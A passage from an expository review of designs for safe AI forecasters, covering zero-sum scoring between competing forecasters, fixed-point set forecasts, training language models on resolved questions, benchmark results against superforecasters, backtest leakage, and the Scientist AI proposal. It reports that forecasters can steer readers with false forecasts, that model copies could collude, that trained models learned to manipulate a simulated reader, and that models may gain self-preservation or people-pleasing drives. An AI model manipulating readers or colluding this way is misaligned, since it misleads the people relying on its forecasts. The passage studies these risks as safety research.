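Hudson starts from Othman and Sandholm's (2010) proof that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a reader who consults one forecaster and always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify which ones are good. Dropping symmetry allows more options, such as Oesterheld and Conitzer's (2020) scheme, which lets the expert choose the action and rewards it in proportion to how well things turn out for the reader. But somebody then has to specify what counts as a good outcome, and Hudson points out that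 the scheme can fail if the outcome changes the reader's values or her ability to report them. The scheme also gives the system a reason to choose its answers for their effects on the world, which an oracle was supposed to avoid.

### Choosing at random now and then

The reader can test the forecast for B by occasionally taking B even though A looks better. Suppose she takes the worse-looking action 1 time in 100. This alone doesn't make honesty the better strategy. The honest forecaster's expected loss is about 0.248, while the one that reports 0.05 for A has an expected loss of about 0.094, because its false forecast is rarely tested.

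The reader also has to give the rare tests more weight, by dividing each loss by the probability of the action she took. The expected total is then the expected loss for A plus the expected loss for B, whichever action looks better. With honest forecasts, this is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Reporting 0.05 for A raises it by 0.45² = 0.2025, and the forecaster gains nothing by changing the reader's choice.

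A 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues shows that some such randomness is unavoidable in a decision market. In these markets, people trade on what would happen under each decision, and the prices determine which one gets made. As *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) states the theorem, the market strictly rewards honesty only if every decision has some chance of being made.

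In the example, taking B once in a hundred times lowers the average chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.496. But "every decision" includes disastrous ones, and few people would release a dangerous virus because a random draw selected that option. If the forecaster predicts that they will refuse, it can steer them away from any action by forecasting a disaster, and that forecast will never be tested. Choosing at random less often reduces the danger but, as with erasures, slows learning. Hudson adds that the correction requires the exact probabilities with which people choose, which they may not know.

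### Setting forecasters against each other

In the lending model of *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, people report at the same time, without seeing the reports they will be judged against. None of them can be sure which decision will follow, so reporting honestly can be in their interest even if the decision rule involves no chance.

Hudson uses several forecasters differently. Each forecaster's score is its result under a proper scoring rule minus the others' average, so the scores always add up to zero. If the reader takes an unpredictable action, every forecaster finds it equally hard to predict, so none of them loses by it. For each action, the reader believes whichever forecast she likes best, and then takes the action that looks best. Hudson (2024) calls this rule "optimistic" in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*.

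With two forecasters and squared error, actions A and B give these expected scores:

| Reports | Action taken | Score of forecaster 1 | Score of forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | A | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster 1 reports 0.05 for A | A | −0.2025 | +0.2025 |
| Forecaster 1 reports 0.6 for B | B | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both report 0.05 for A | B | 0 | 0 |

If only one forecaster lies, it loses. If both understate A, the reader takes B and neither forecaster loses anything, but either could gain 0.2025 by switching to an honest forecast for A. The reader would then believe the higher number and take A, leaving the other forecaster with a false forecast for the action taken.

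Hudson proves that this argument works in general. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can raise its expected score by changing only its own reports. In every equilibrium with two or more forecasters, the reader takes the action she would have chosen if she had known the truth, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this kind of guarantee must be zero-sum in this way, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

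The guarantee is weaker for actions the reader doesn't take. Suppose there is a third action, C, which succeeds three times in ten. If one forecaster reports 0 for C, its rival can report 0.51, which makes C look better than A, and the reader will take it. The rival's penalty is then 0.21² = 0.0441, while the first forecaster's is 0.3² = 0.09. This threat rules out reports for C below 0.1, but a report of 0.2 is safe, because a rival that exploited it would receive a larger penalty than the first forecaster.

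That is good enough for choosing an action but not for studying the alternatives. A reader who also wants accurate forecasts for C can choose at random, but only among actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions on how she randomises, the forecasts are honest for every action that has a chance of being taken. This improves on using one forecaster, because she never has to risk a disaster to keep the forecasts honest. A different rule, which always takes an action the forecasters disagree about, rewards honest forecasts for every action, but the slightest error by one forecaster leads to an arbitrary choice.

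### Different knowledge and collusion

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one of them is mistaken, the threat that deters lies gives the other a reason to manipulate the reader. Suppose the second forecaster sincerely believes that C never succeeds. The first knows that C has a 30% chance of success but reports 0.51, and gains 0.0459 when the reader chooses C. The reader's chance of success falls from 50% to 30%. Hudson names this assumption as the main one to relax in future theoretical work, and considers it less of a concern when both forecasts come from the same model.

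Using one model for both makes collusion more of a worry, though. The scores add up to zero whatever the forecasters report, so two that both understate A do as well as two honest ones. If they shared another goal that B served, they could pursue it together without lowering their scores. The only deterrent is that either one could gain 0.2025 by breaking the pact. Two copies of a model that plans ahead might resist that temptation, since each could expect the other to break the pact at the same moment, and then neither would gain.

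Cooperation between forecasters isn't always harmful. Some readers may prefer to average the forecasts rather than ignore the less favourable one. Hudson proves that averaging works with two forecasters if the reader's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, a single honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others' false reports about the best action. The 2024 version shows that averaging still works in that case if groups of forecasters can change their reports together to earn higher scores, or if the reader occasionally leaves one forecaster out of the average at random.

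### What the experiments found

Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated reader had random preferences and usually took the actions that looked best. The training signal included the forecast's effect on the reader's choice, so a model could learn directly that a false forecast changes which action the reader takes.

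Models trained in the ordinary way learned to exploit this. They became very accurate about the actions the reader took. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then fell sharply, and the reader's results stopped improving. Models trained with the zero-sum score improved on both measures of accuracy, and the reader's results kept improving.

The zero-sum training had two versions. One scored the model against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other used dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train manipulation out of models that already manipulated the reader. The dropout version reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it, which is roughly what training on old records does. Hudson suspects that small disagreements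 help because the more accurate forecast gains if the reader takes the disputed action.

These results are encouraging about the training signal. In both versions, each update treats the rival's forecast as fixed, so it pushes the model towards breaking any agreement with the rival. But the models were small and couldn't plan, and their two forecasts came from nearly the same knowledge. The experiments therefore don't test either serious failure, a large gap in knowledge or deliberate collusion.

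### When the list of actions is too coarse

Conditional forecasts remove the reader's influence only if the actions they condition on are specific enough. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much he will enjoy each nearby restaurant. If a forecaster says he won't enjoy one of them, the diner may order something cheap there and make the forecast come true. He could instead list every dish at every restaurant, but that list would be very long.

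He can avoid comparing every dish by splitting the list in half, asking what will happen if he picks from each half, keeping the better half and repeating. This finds the best of 1,024 dishes in ten comparisons, and Hudson proves that the incentives for honesty remain. A powerful forecaster could shorten this to one comparison by first predicting which dish he will choose. He would then ask what will happen if he picks that dish and if he picks from the others.

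This works less well when a forecast has many readers. A regulator could ask how likely a bank is to fail if she lends it money and if she doesn't. But if depositors see the forecasts too, they may withdraw their savings whatever she does. She would have to list their actions as well as her own, and she doesn't control what they do.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig thinks that influence is the wrong thing to remove, since people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do. He is concerned about the oracle's freedom to choose when several forecasts would come true.

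In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be self-consistent, but 0.8 is unstable. If the forecast were slightly lower, the true chance would be lower still, and repeated updating would bring the forecast down to 0.1. As with the newspaper's bank, the oracle's choice of forecast would help decide whether the startup succeeds.

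Heitzig has the oracle use a fixed rule to select the set of probabilities it reports. It isn't enough to require that the set contain the chance of success after the announcement. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and do not overlap, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives no information about the chance of success.

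He therefore asks for more. Someone who hears a set may narrow it down and act on only part of it, or may ignore it altogether. Let *f*(*C*′) be the chance of success if people adopt the set *C*′, with *f*(∅) the chance if the oracle gives no answer. A set *C* is strongly self-consistent if

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

So every way of using the answer leads to a probability in the set, and the set contains no others. In the startup example, the set {0.1} fails because ignoring it leads to a 0.4 chance of success, the same as with no answer.

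Many sets may satisfy the equation, but there is always a smallest one, contained in all the others, and the oracle reports that set. It exists because enlarging *C* can only add to the collection on the right of the equation, and by the Knaster–Tarski theorem an operation of this kind has a least fixed point, the smallest set it leaves unchanged. If the answer has no effect on events, the set contains just one number, the ordinary forecast.

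The oracle can compute the set from below.

1. Start with no answer at all. The chance of success is 0.4, so 0.4 goes into the set.
2. Work out what would happen if people heard "0.4". The chance would be about 0.31, so that goes in too.
3. The set {0.31, 0.4} has four subsets, counting the empty one. Trying them all adds about 0.23 and 0.27.
4. Carry on until nothing new appears, including any limit that the numbers approach.

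The result contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts below the tipping point of 0.8 and moves down. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed version that starts with all the self-consistent forecasts included, which here gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. He leaves open which version is better.

### The bank again

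Scattered points are awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers a version that allows only intervals. He proves that the interval then runs from the probability with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating would reach from that probability. If his assumptions hold, the oracle would report "between 0.1 and 0.25" for the bank that fails with probability 0.1 + 0.6*p* after a forecast of *p*.

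- **The response to single forecasts.** It must have no jumps and must never fall as the forecast rises. The bank's formula meets this condition.
- **The response to ranges.** Announcing a range must not provoke a reaction outside the reactions to the single numbers in it, which here run from 0.16 to 0.25. The formula doesn't cover ranges, so this needs a further assumption. If depositors act on the midpoint, 0.175, the bank fails with probability 0.205 and the condition holds. If vagueness frightens them into acting as though the forecast were 0.5, the probability is 0.4 and the reported range is wrong.
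- **The starting point.** The bank must fail with probability 0.1 when the oracle declines to answer, as the earlier discussion supposed for a bank with no forecast. If the refusal itself alarmed people and raised this to 0.15, the interval would start at 0.15.

Even when all this holds, the interval is wider than its readers need. If depositors act on any part of it, the chance of failure is at least 0.16. The interval extends below that only to cover the case where they ignore the answer.

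A wide range also leaves the difficult choice to the reader. A depositor who would withdraw her money at a risk above 0.2 can't tell from "0.1 to 0.25" what to do. If she and everyone else prepare for the worst, they will act on 0.25 and make that the actual risk. The effect could be much worse for the newspaper's bank, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The even-handed answer would include both 0.1 and 0.9, and cautious readers who acted on the top figure would make a run probable. Heitzig's rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but the outcome may then depend on the readers' attitude to uncertainty.

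### Checking the set

One outcome is very little evidence of whether a set was right. If a fifth of such banks fail, that is consistent with both "0.1 to 0.25" and "0 to 1". Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, study the related case of a forecaster who is unsure of the probability itself and believes, for example, that the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8. Each report then has a range of expected scores, and the forecaster may be unable to rank two reports whose ranges overlap. Earlier researchers had proved that no fixed scoring rule of the usual kind strictly rewards such forecasters for reporting their true set of probabilities.

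Singh and colleagues avoid this by asking the reader how she might turn a set into a decision, for instance by averaging or by preparing for the worst. She reveals only the probability of each method, and the scoring rule picks one at random. A forecaster who knew that she would average could report 0.7 alone without a lower score, but the random choice makes the score depend on the rest of the set too. Their approach assumes that the reader has such methods and shares their probabilities, and it addresses a forecaster's uncertainty rather than the effects of publishing an answer.

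Heitzig avoids scoring sets by having a network predict a single probability for each report the oracle might give. An ordinary proper scoring rule compares the network's prediction for the published report with what happened. A separate search program then uses the network's predictions to find the least fixed point. Heitzig suggests also using the least fixed point to choose among self-consistent answers in Scientist AI, which a later section covers.

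The network therefore has to estimate the reaction to every answer the search might consider. With probabilities rounded to two decimal places, there are 5,151 possible intervals, and the oracle publishes only one each time. Heitzig lists how to learn the reactions to the others as an open question. The task is easier under the conditions in the bank example, because the search needs only the reactions to single numbers, but the oracle would still rarely publish single numbers.

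This is the same gap that let a forecaster lie about action A. If the estimated chance of a run on the newspaper's bank with no forecast is 0.59, the interval is 0.1 to 0.59, but if the estimate is 0.61, the interval is 0.61 to 0.9. A small error in this unchecked estimate could therefore replace a mostly reassuring answer with an alarming one. Occasionally withholding the answer would test that estimate, and occasionally publishing a different interval at random would test other estimates, but some of those intervals might start a run on the bank.

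## Training forecasters on questions that have been resolved

The designs in the last two sections assume an accurate forecaster. Developers can now build a fairly good one by taking a language model already trained on a great deal of text and training it further on questions that have been resolved.

1. Collect questions with known answers, such as "Will the central bank cut rates in March?", along with the rules for settling them.
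2. For each question, choose a date before anyone knew the answer, and give the model only news from before that date.
3. Have the model reason in writing and then state a probability.
4. Grade the probability against what happened, using a proper scoring rule. The usual choice is squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score.
5. Adjust the model to make the better-scoring answers, and the reasoning behind them, more likely.

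Developers can train a language model to forecast on questions that have already been resolved because the model's knowledge stops at some date. A model whose training text ends in April 2025 has to predict the result of a July 2025 election, even if its developers know who won.

### Fitting to outcomes, or rewarding them

The last step can take two forms. In fitting, developers show the model a question with its outcome and directly raise the probability it gives to that outcome. This gives a precise correction every time, but it teaches only the final number. Teaching the reasoning by example is harder because good worked examples of forecasting are scarce. Danny Halawi and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training a model to imitate reasoning whose forecasts had scored better than a prediction market's. Choosing examples by their results may teach the model overconfidence unless the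 developers guard against it. If an event has a 0.8 chance and then happens, reasoning that ended in 0.95 will score better than a market forecast of 0.8, even though 0.8 was the right probability.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own reasoning, and training strengthens the reasoning that scored well. This needs no worked examples, but the rewards are noisy because bad reasoning about a yes-or-no question still favors the correct outcome about half the time.

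In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used this method on a small model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and about 100,000 questions generated by a program. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it could have remembered the outcome.

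On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven answers from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before training. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time and probably a far larger one, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices were much more accurate, with a score of 0.151.

The trained model's forecasts contained some information that the market prices lacked. In a simulation that placed one small bet on every question, the model made a profit of $52 on stakes of $433. Almost all of the profit came from questions where the market price was near 50%. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which owns the method that generated the extra questions, so an independent replication would be useful.

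### How training can spoil a proper scoring rule

Turtel and colleagues' first attempt produced a badly overconfident forecaster. They used a standard algorithm called GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times, compares each score with the group's average, and divides the differences by the spread of the scores. About 39% of the forecaster's predictions were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. When they left out the division, the share within ten points fell to 8%.

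A small example shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has a 0.9 chance, and the model tries two answers, 0.9 and 1.

- If the event happens, the losses are 0.01 and 0, so the answer of 1 wins by 0.01.
- If it doesn't, the losses are 0.81 and 1, so the answer of 0.9 wins by 0.19.

The second case is nine times rarer, but its margin is nineteen times larger, so the honest answer scores better on average. Dividing by the spread discards the size of the margin and makes every win count the same. The answer of 1 then wins nine times in ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though the scoring rule is proper. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts to extremes, and suggests stopping early as one of several remedies.

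### Making questions from the news

Prediction markets supply few questions, and most are yes-or-no. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another remove the bad ones. About 52,000 of 745,000 candidate questions remained. An example in the same style is "Who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025?"

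Over 40% of the questions that passed the early checks contained their own answer. Chandak and colleagues removed these leaks. When they trained the model with the leaks left in, it got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

When a question has no list of options, the model has to name an answer and give the probability *q* that it is right. The scoring rule is the one described earlier for naming a side effect, so an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average if the model reports *q* honestly. On a hard question, this is barely more than the 0 it would score by answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.0025 on average. The model trained on this rule answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

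Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for every right answer. The bonus doesn't depend on *q*, so the model still does best by reporting its true probability. The 5% guess now scores 0.0525 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, giving it news published at least a month before each answer was known. The trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about fifteen times its size. It also named the right answer more often than the even larger Qwen3-235B, though some other large models did better on that measure. The results are good evidence that the training helps, but the models it was compared with are now old, so they don't show how a trained model would compare with the best systems of late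 2026.

In both projects the developers fetched the news for the model. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model to search for itself, with 2,113 Polymarket questions for training and 265 for testing. This should make a forecaster more useful, but a system that chooses its own web queries is partly agentic by the definition given at the start. If the filter misses a page that reports the outcome, training will reward the model for finding that page.

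### The standing against skilled humans

Many leading systems in public contests use a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. The code gathers news, gets forecasts from several models, which may or may not have had the training described above, and combines them.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half the questions come from prediction platforms, and programs generate the rest from data series such as share prices. AI systems are compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the institute's *AI models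 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first, and the data were not enough to tell whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters'.

But the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the institute had to use statistical adjustments to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better in teams and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the institute concedes that the baseline is old.

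The scores on questions from prediction platforms are also hard to interpret because forecasters see a recent market price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, Dominus (2026) calculates that copying this price would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than copying. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Cassi and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, beat the copying score by 5.67 and 4.67 points. But the superforecasters' score rests on only 57 questions, and no entry clearly beat the market after Dominus allowed for having tested 527 entries.

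Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has more recent comparisons of bots with humans. It gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

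| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer tournament, four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The spring comparison covered only 99 questions, and Metaculus cautions that failing to find a difference isn't the same as showing a tie.

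On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, but the Cup and the team results together are good evidence that the top bots forecast about as well as skilled humans on questions that resolve within a few months.

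### Why scores on old questions can mislead

These contests use live questions, so nobody can know the answers in advance. Turtel and Chandak, like most researchers who train forecasters, had to test theirs on questions that had already been resolved, a method called backtesting. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting based on backtests, because information from after the forecast date easily leaks into them.

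Information from after the cutoff date can reach the model through the news it is given. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. The top results were about American politics, although hardly anyone linked that date with politics until the Capitol riot in 2021. One page carried the wrong date. Another was probably old enough but ranked highly because later events had influenced the search engine's rankings. For this reason, Chandak and colleagues used stored monthly copies of news sites instead of search engines.

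The answer can also be in the model already. Developers publish a knowledge cut-off, but the training data may include some later text. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cut-off of October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting between Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, though it might have guessed from earlier reports of a planned meeting. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a central bank's statement from 2021. The model doesn't have to infer that inflation is about to rise if it was trained on commentary from 2022. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that cleaning the test questions can't remove what a model has already absorbed. Using only events from after the model's release is much safer.

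Hindsight can also enter a backtest through the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could already be known is "no", and a model that knows the date of the test can infer this without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. Questions written from news reports can also reveal their answers, because journalists mostly report what happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

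Even with clean questions, a large test may contain less evidence than it seems to, because one event can decide many outcomes. For example, an evenly matched 2024 election could decide most of a hundred questions about policy in 2025 if each has a 0.9 chance of "yes" when one party wins and a 0.1 chance when the other does.

- An honest forecaster says 0.5 every time and gets a loss of 0.25 whoever wins.
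- A forecaster that gambles on the first party says 0.9 every time. Its expected loss is 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses, or 0.41 on average.

The gambler is a much worse forecaster, but half the time it scores very well. If developers test several models that favor different outcomes, one of the gamblers will probably get the best score, and the developers may well deploy it. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates. Training on a single period has a similar weakness, since the model can be rewarded many times for learning one fact about who won.

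### Events that yield few grades

The questions that matter most for safety are often about the distant future or about things that have never happened. A forecaster can learn little about either from being graded on resolved questions. *Do Your Own Research* sets its forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the answer, and the Metaculus Cup covers four months. A developer who trained on fifty-year questions would wait fifty years for the first grade. Using questions from 1976 wouldn't solve this, because every capable language model already knows about events since then.

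Squared error also gives little weight to rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening this year, and a forecaster says 0.1%. This tenfold error adds 0.009², or 0.000081, to the forecaster's expected loss. Even a perfect forecaster would have an expected loss of 0.0099, more than a hundred times as large, because the outcome is uncertain. You would need a very large number of similar risks to notice the mistake in the scores, and for an unprecedented event there may be none.

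Even top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, such as Navier-Stokes, that year. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so the pattern over the years is stronger evidence than this one forecast. One explanation for the pattern is that forecasters start from how often similar things happened in the past, which usually works well but may not when a technology is changing quickly. Another is that the underestimates are a single mistake repeated across many related questions.

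AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts, which the previous section relied on. According to the same article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

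Consistency checks can find some errors before the outcome is known. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1. If a forecaster gives a 0.3 chance that a treaty will last until 2050 and a 0.5 chance that it won't, at least one number is wrong. At those prices, you could buy a bet on each side for 0.8 in total and be sure of collecting 1. This guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. Similarly, the chance that something happens by 2040 can't be higher than the chance that it happens by 2050.

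*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) develops many such checks and a way to correct a forecaster's answers by removing the profit. Chandak and colleagues report that consistency correlates closely with accuracy, and that their training improved one consistency measure by 44% on questions running up to 2028. This is useful evidence that training on short-term questions carries over to longer-term ones. But a forecaster that answered 0.5 to both the treaty question and its negation would pass the first check without any knowledge of the treaty, and one that gave every disaster a tenth of its true probability could still be consistent.

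### Old outcomes are fixed and live ones are not

Training on resolved questions has a safety advantage because their outcomes are already fixed, so a forecast is never rewarded for influencing what happens. However, this does not establish how the model will behave once people read its forecasts.

Live questions remove most of the leakage, since nobody has yet written about the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on a continuing stream of live questions and rewards them based on the real outcomes. This is about as safe as training on old questions as long as nobody acts on the forecasts. But if people act on a forecast before it is graded, training can reward the model for influencing the outcome. The danger grows if a company keeps training its model on forecasts it has sold to governments and banks, or on bets large enough to move a market price that other people watch.

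Developers can avoid most of this danger by keeping the training forecasts secret until the events have happened. Like Chandak and colleagues, they can generate as many questions as they want, so they can treat every one as an erasure event without withholding an answer from any user. This also eases the counterfactual oracle's shortage of graded answers. However, questions made from news articles may differ from the ones people ask, so a forecaster that does well on them may not do well on users' questions.

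Krueger and colleagues tested whether models in small simulated worlds would learn to exert influence when it was rewarded. This happened mostly when the researchers repeatedly selected the best-scoring models. Turtel and Chandak's accuracy results can't show whether a capable language model would learn to do this, because their questions gave the model no opportunity to influence anything. A direct test would train two copies of a forecaster on the same live questions, let people act on only one copy's forecasts, and then compare how the two forecast when both have readers.

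A game may be the safest place to test whether a forecaster learns to use the influence its forecasts have on events. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to study forecasts of cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They could run the same saved game twice, showing the players a forecast only once, and the difference between the runs would measure the forecast's influence directly. They could then train the forecaster on games in which the players had seen its forecasts and check whether it learns to use that influence.

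## The Scientist AI proposal: training a predictor without goals

The forecasters in the previous section began as language models, which learn to continue text that people wrote. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and scientific director of the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, thinks this is a problem because people write with purposes, and a model that learns to imitate them may also pick up their drives, such as self-preservation. In his view, rewarding the model for answers people like then trains it to please them, whether or not the answers are true. LawZero is trying to build a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training would give it no goals in the world.

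The idea has gone through several versions. In 2024, Bengio and several co-authors worked out how a Bayesian oracle could put an upper limit on the chance that an agent's next action causes harm. A long statement in February 2025 warned of catastrophic risks from superintelligent agents and offered Scientist AI as a safer path. *The Scientist AI* by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), published in March, is a non-technical overview. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) presents the formal case for the system's safety. LawZero announced it on 2 July, and a revised text is dated 14 July.

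Fornasiere and colleagues describe an agent as combining intelligence, a range of possible actions and a preference for some outcomes over others. They want a system with as much intelligence as possible, few possible actions and no preferences.

### Any statement that could be true

The central part of Scientist AI is a predictor, written Q. A user gives Q a statement and any assumptions it should make, and Q returns the probability that the statement is true. The statement can be in ordinary language, mathematics or code, as long as it describes a definite property of the world. A claim about rain in Montreal on a particular day qualifies, as does "Yoshua prefers red to other colors", but "Red is the best color" doesn't.

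Q is meant to answer far more questions than a prediction oracle would accept. A prediction oracle can forecast what a trial of a new liver-cancer drug will report. Q should also be able to estimate whether the drug works, or whether the company's chemists privately believe it does, even though nobody may ever observe these things. Scientist AI therefore aims to answer many of the questions a general honest oracle could, although only with probabilities. The doctor who wanted to know whether a drug was "good for patients" would have to ask about statements with definite truth values, perhaps one about survival and another about nausea. If her wording is still ambiguous, Bengio and colleagues want Q's answer to reflect that uncertainty rather than a confident guess at the wrong reading.

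### Turning text into evidence

Suppose the raw data include the sentence "This drug shrinks liver tumours", from a press release. Before Q trained on it, software would rewrite it as "The company stated in a press release on 3 March 2026 that the drug shrinks liver tumours." The rewritten sentence is true even if the company's claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualization. They reserve the plain factual form for direct measurements, proved theorems and the output of programs, so tumour sizes from the trial's scans could be stated as facts.

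Q then has to infer whether the drug really shrinks tumours. It is trained to match the posterior, which is the probabilities obtained by applying Bayes' rule to some starting probabilities and the data.

- Suppose the starting probability that the drug works is 0.3. The company would make its claim with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.6 if it doesn't. After the press release, the probability is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39.
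- A hospital with no money in the drug then reports the same effect. It would do so with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. The probability rises to about 0.84.
- A thousand websites copy the press release. They would have copied it whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 0.84.

An ordinary language model trained on the thousand copies would become more likely to repeat the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point with the example of an internet full of pages declaring that the Earth is flat. If those pages were contextualized, the model would learn more from them about the people who write them, and its estimate of the Earth's shape needn't change.

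Users can then ask two different questions about the drug. The answer to "Will the company's doctors say it works?" is a prediction of what people will say, which is all the human simulator in the vault example could supply. "Does it work?" is supposed to be answered with a claim about the drug itself, as the direct translator would answer it. Q can easily learn the difference in fields with plenty of measurements. Learning it is much harder in history or politics, where the data consist almost entirely of things people said, and Q might treat "X is true" as equivalent to "well-informed people believe X".

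Bengio and colleagues expect this not to happen, because one underlying fact can explain many records at once, including measurements, translations, paraphrases and the claims of people who disagree. A reading that differed from the intended one would fit some records and conflict with others. This argument is persuasive for the drug, but less so where a whole society shares a mistake, since "what educated people believe" would also explain many records at once. Bengio and colleagues accept that their argument rests on an empirical premise and suggest testing it, for example by checking whether Q gives the same answer to a claim and its paraphrase, and whether the factual form works in fields where Q has had few examples of it.

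They also specify what the rewriting step must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Somebody has to decide which records count as established facts. Bengio's interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested having existing language models label who said what and pick out facts that almost nobody disputes, with some human oversight. Bengio replied that this was the plan. It may be good enough for a prototype, but it would rely on models of the kind he distrusts to sort the evidence.

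### Reasoning with intermediate statements

Q can answer directly or work through intermediate statements proposed by a second trained component, the Explainer. For the drug, the process might go like this.

1. A user asks whether an independent trial in 2027 will report that tumours shrank.
2. The Explainer proposes a statement that bears on the question: "The drug shrinks liver tumours."
3. Q gives that statement a probability of 0.84.
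4. Q estimates that the trial will report shrinkage with probability 0.8 if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false.
5. The system averages the two cases: 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.1 ≈ 0.69.

A real question would involve several sets of statements, such as one about whether the company picked unusually healthy patients, and the system would average over a sample of these sets. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer has to include a statement about whether the claim is true. This trains Q to assess facts in fields where its data contain only testimony.

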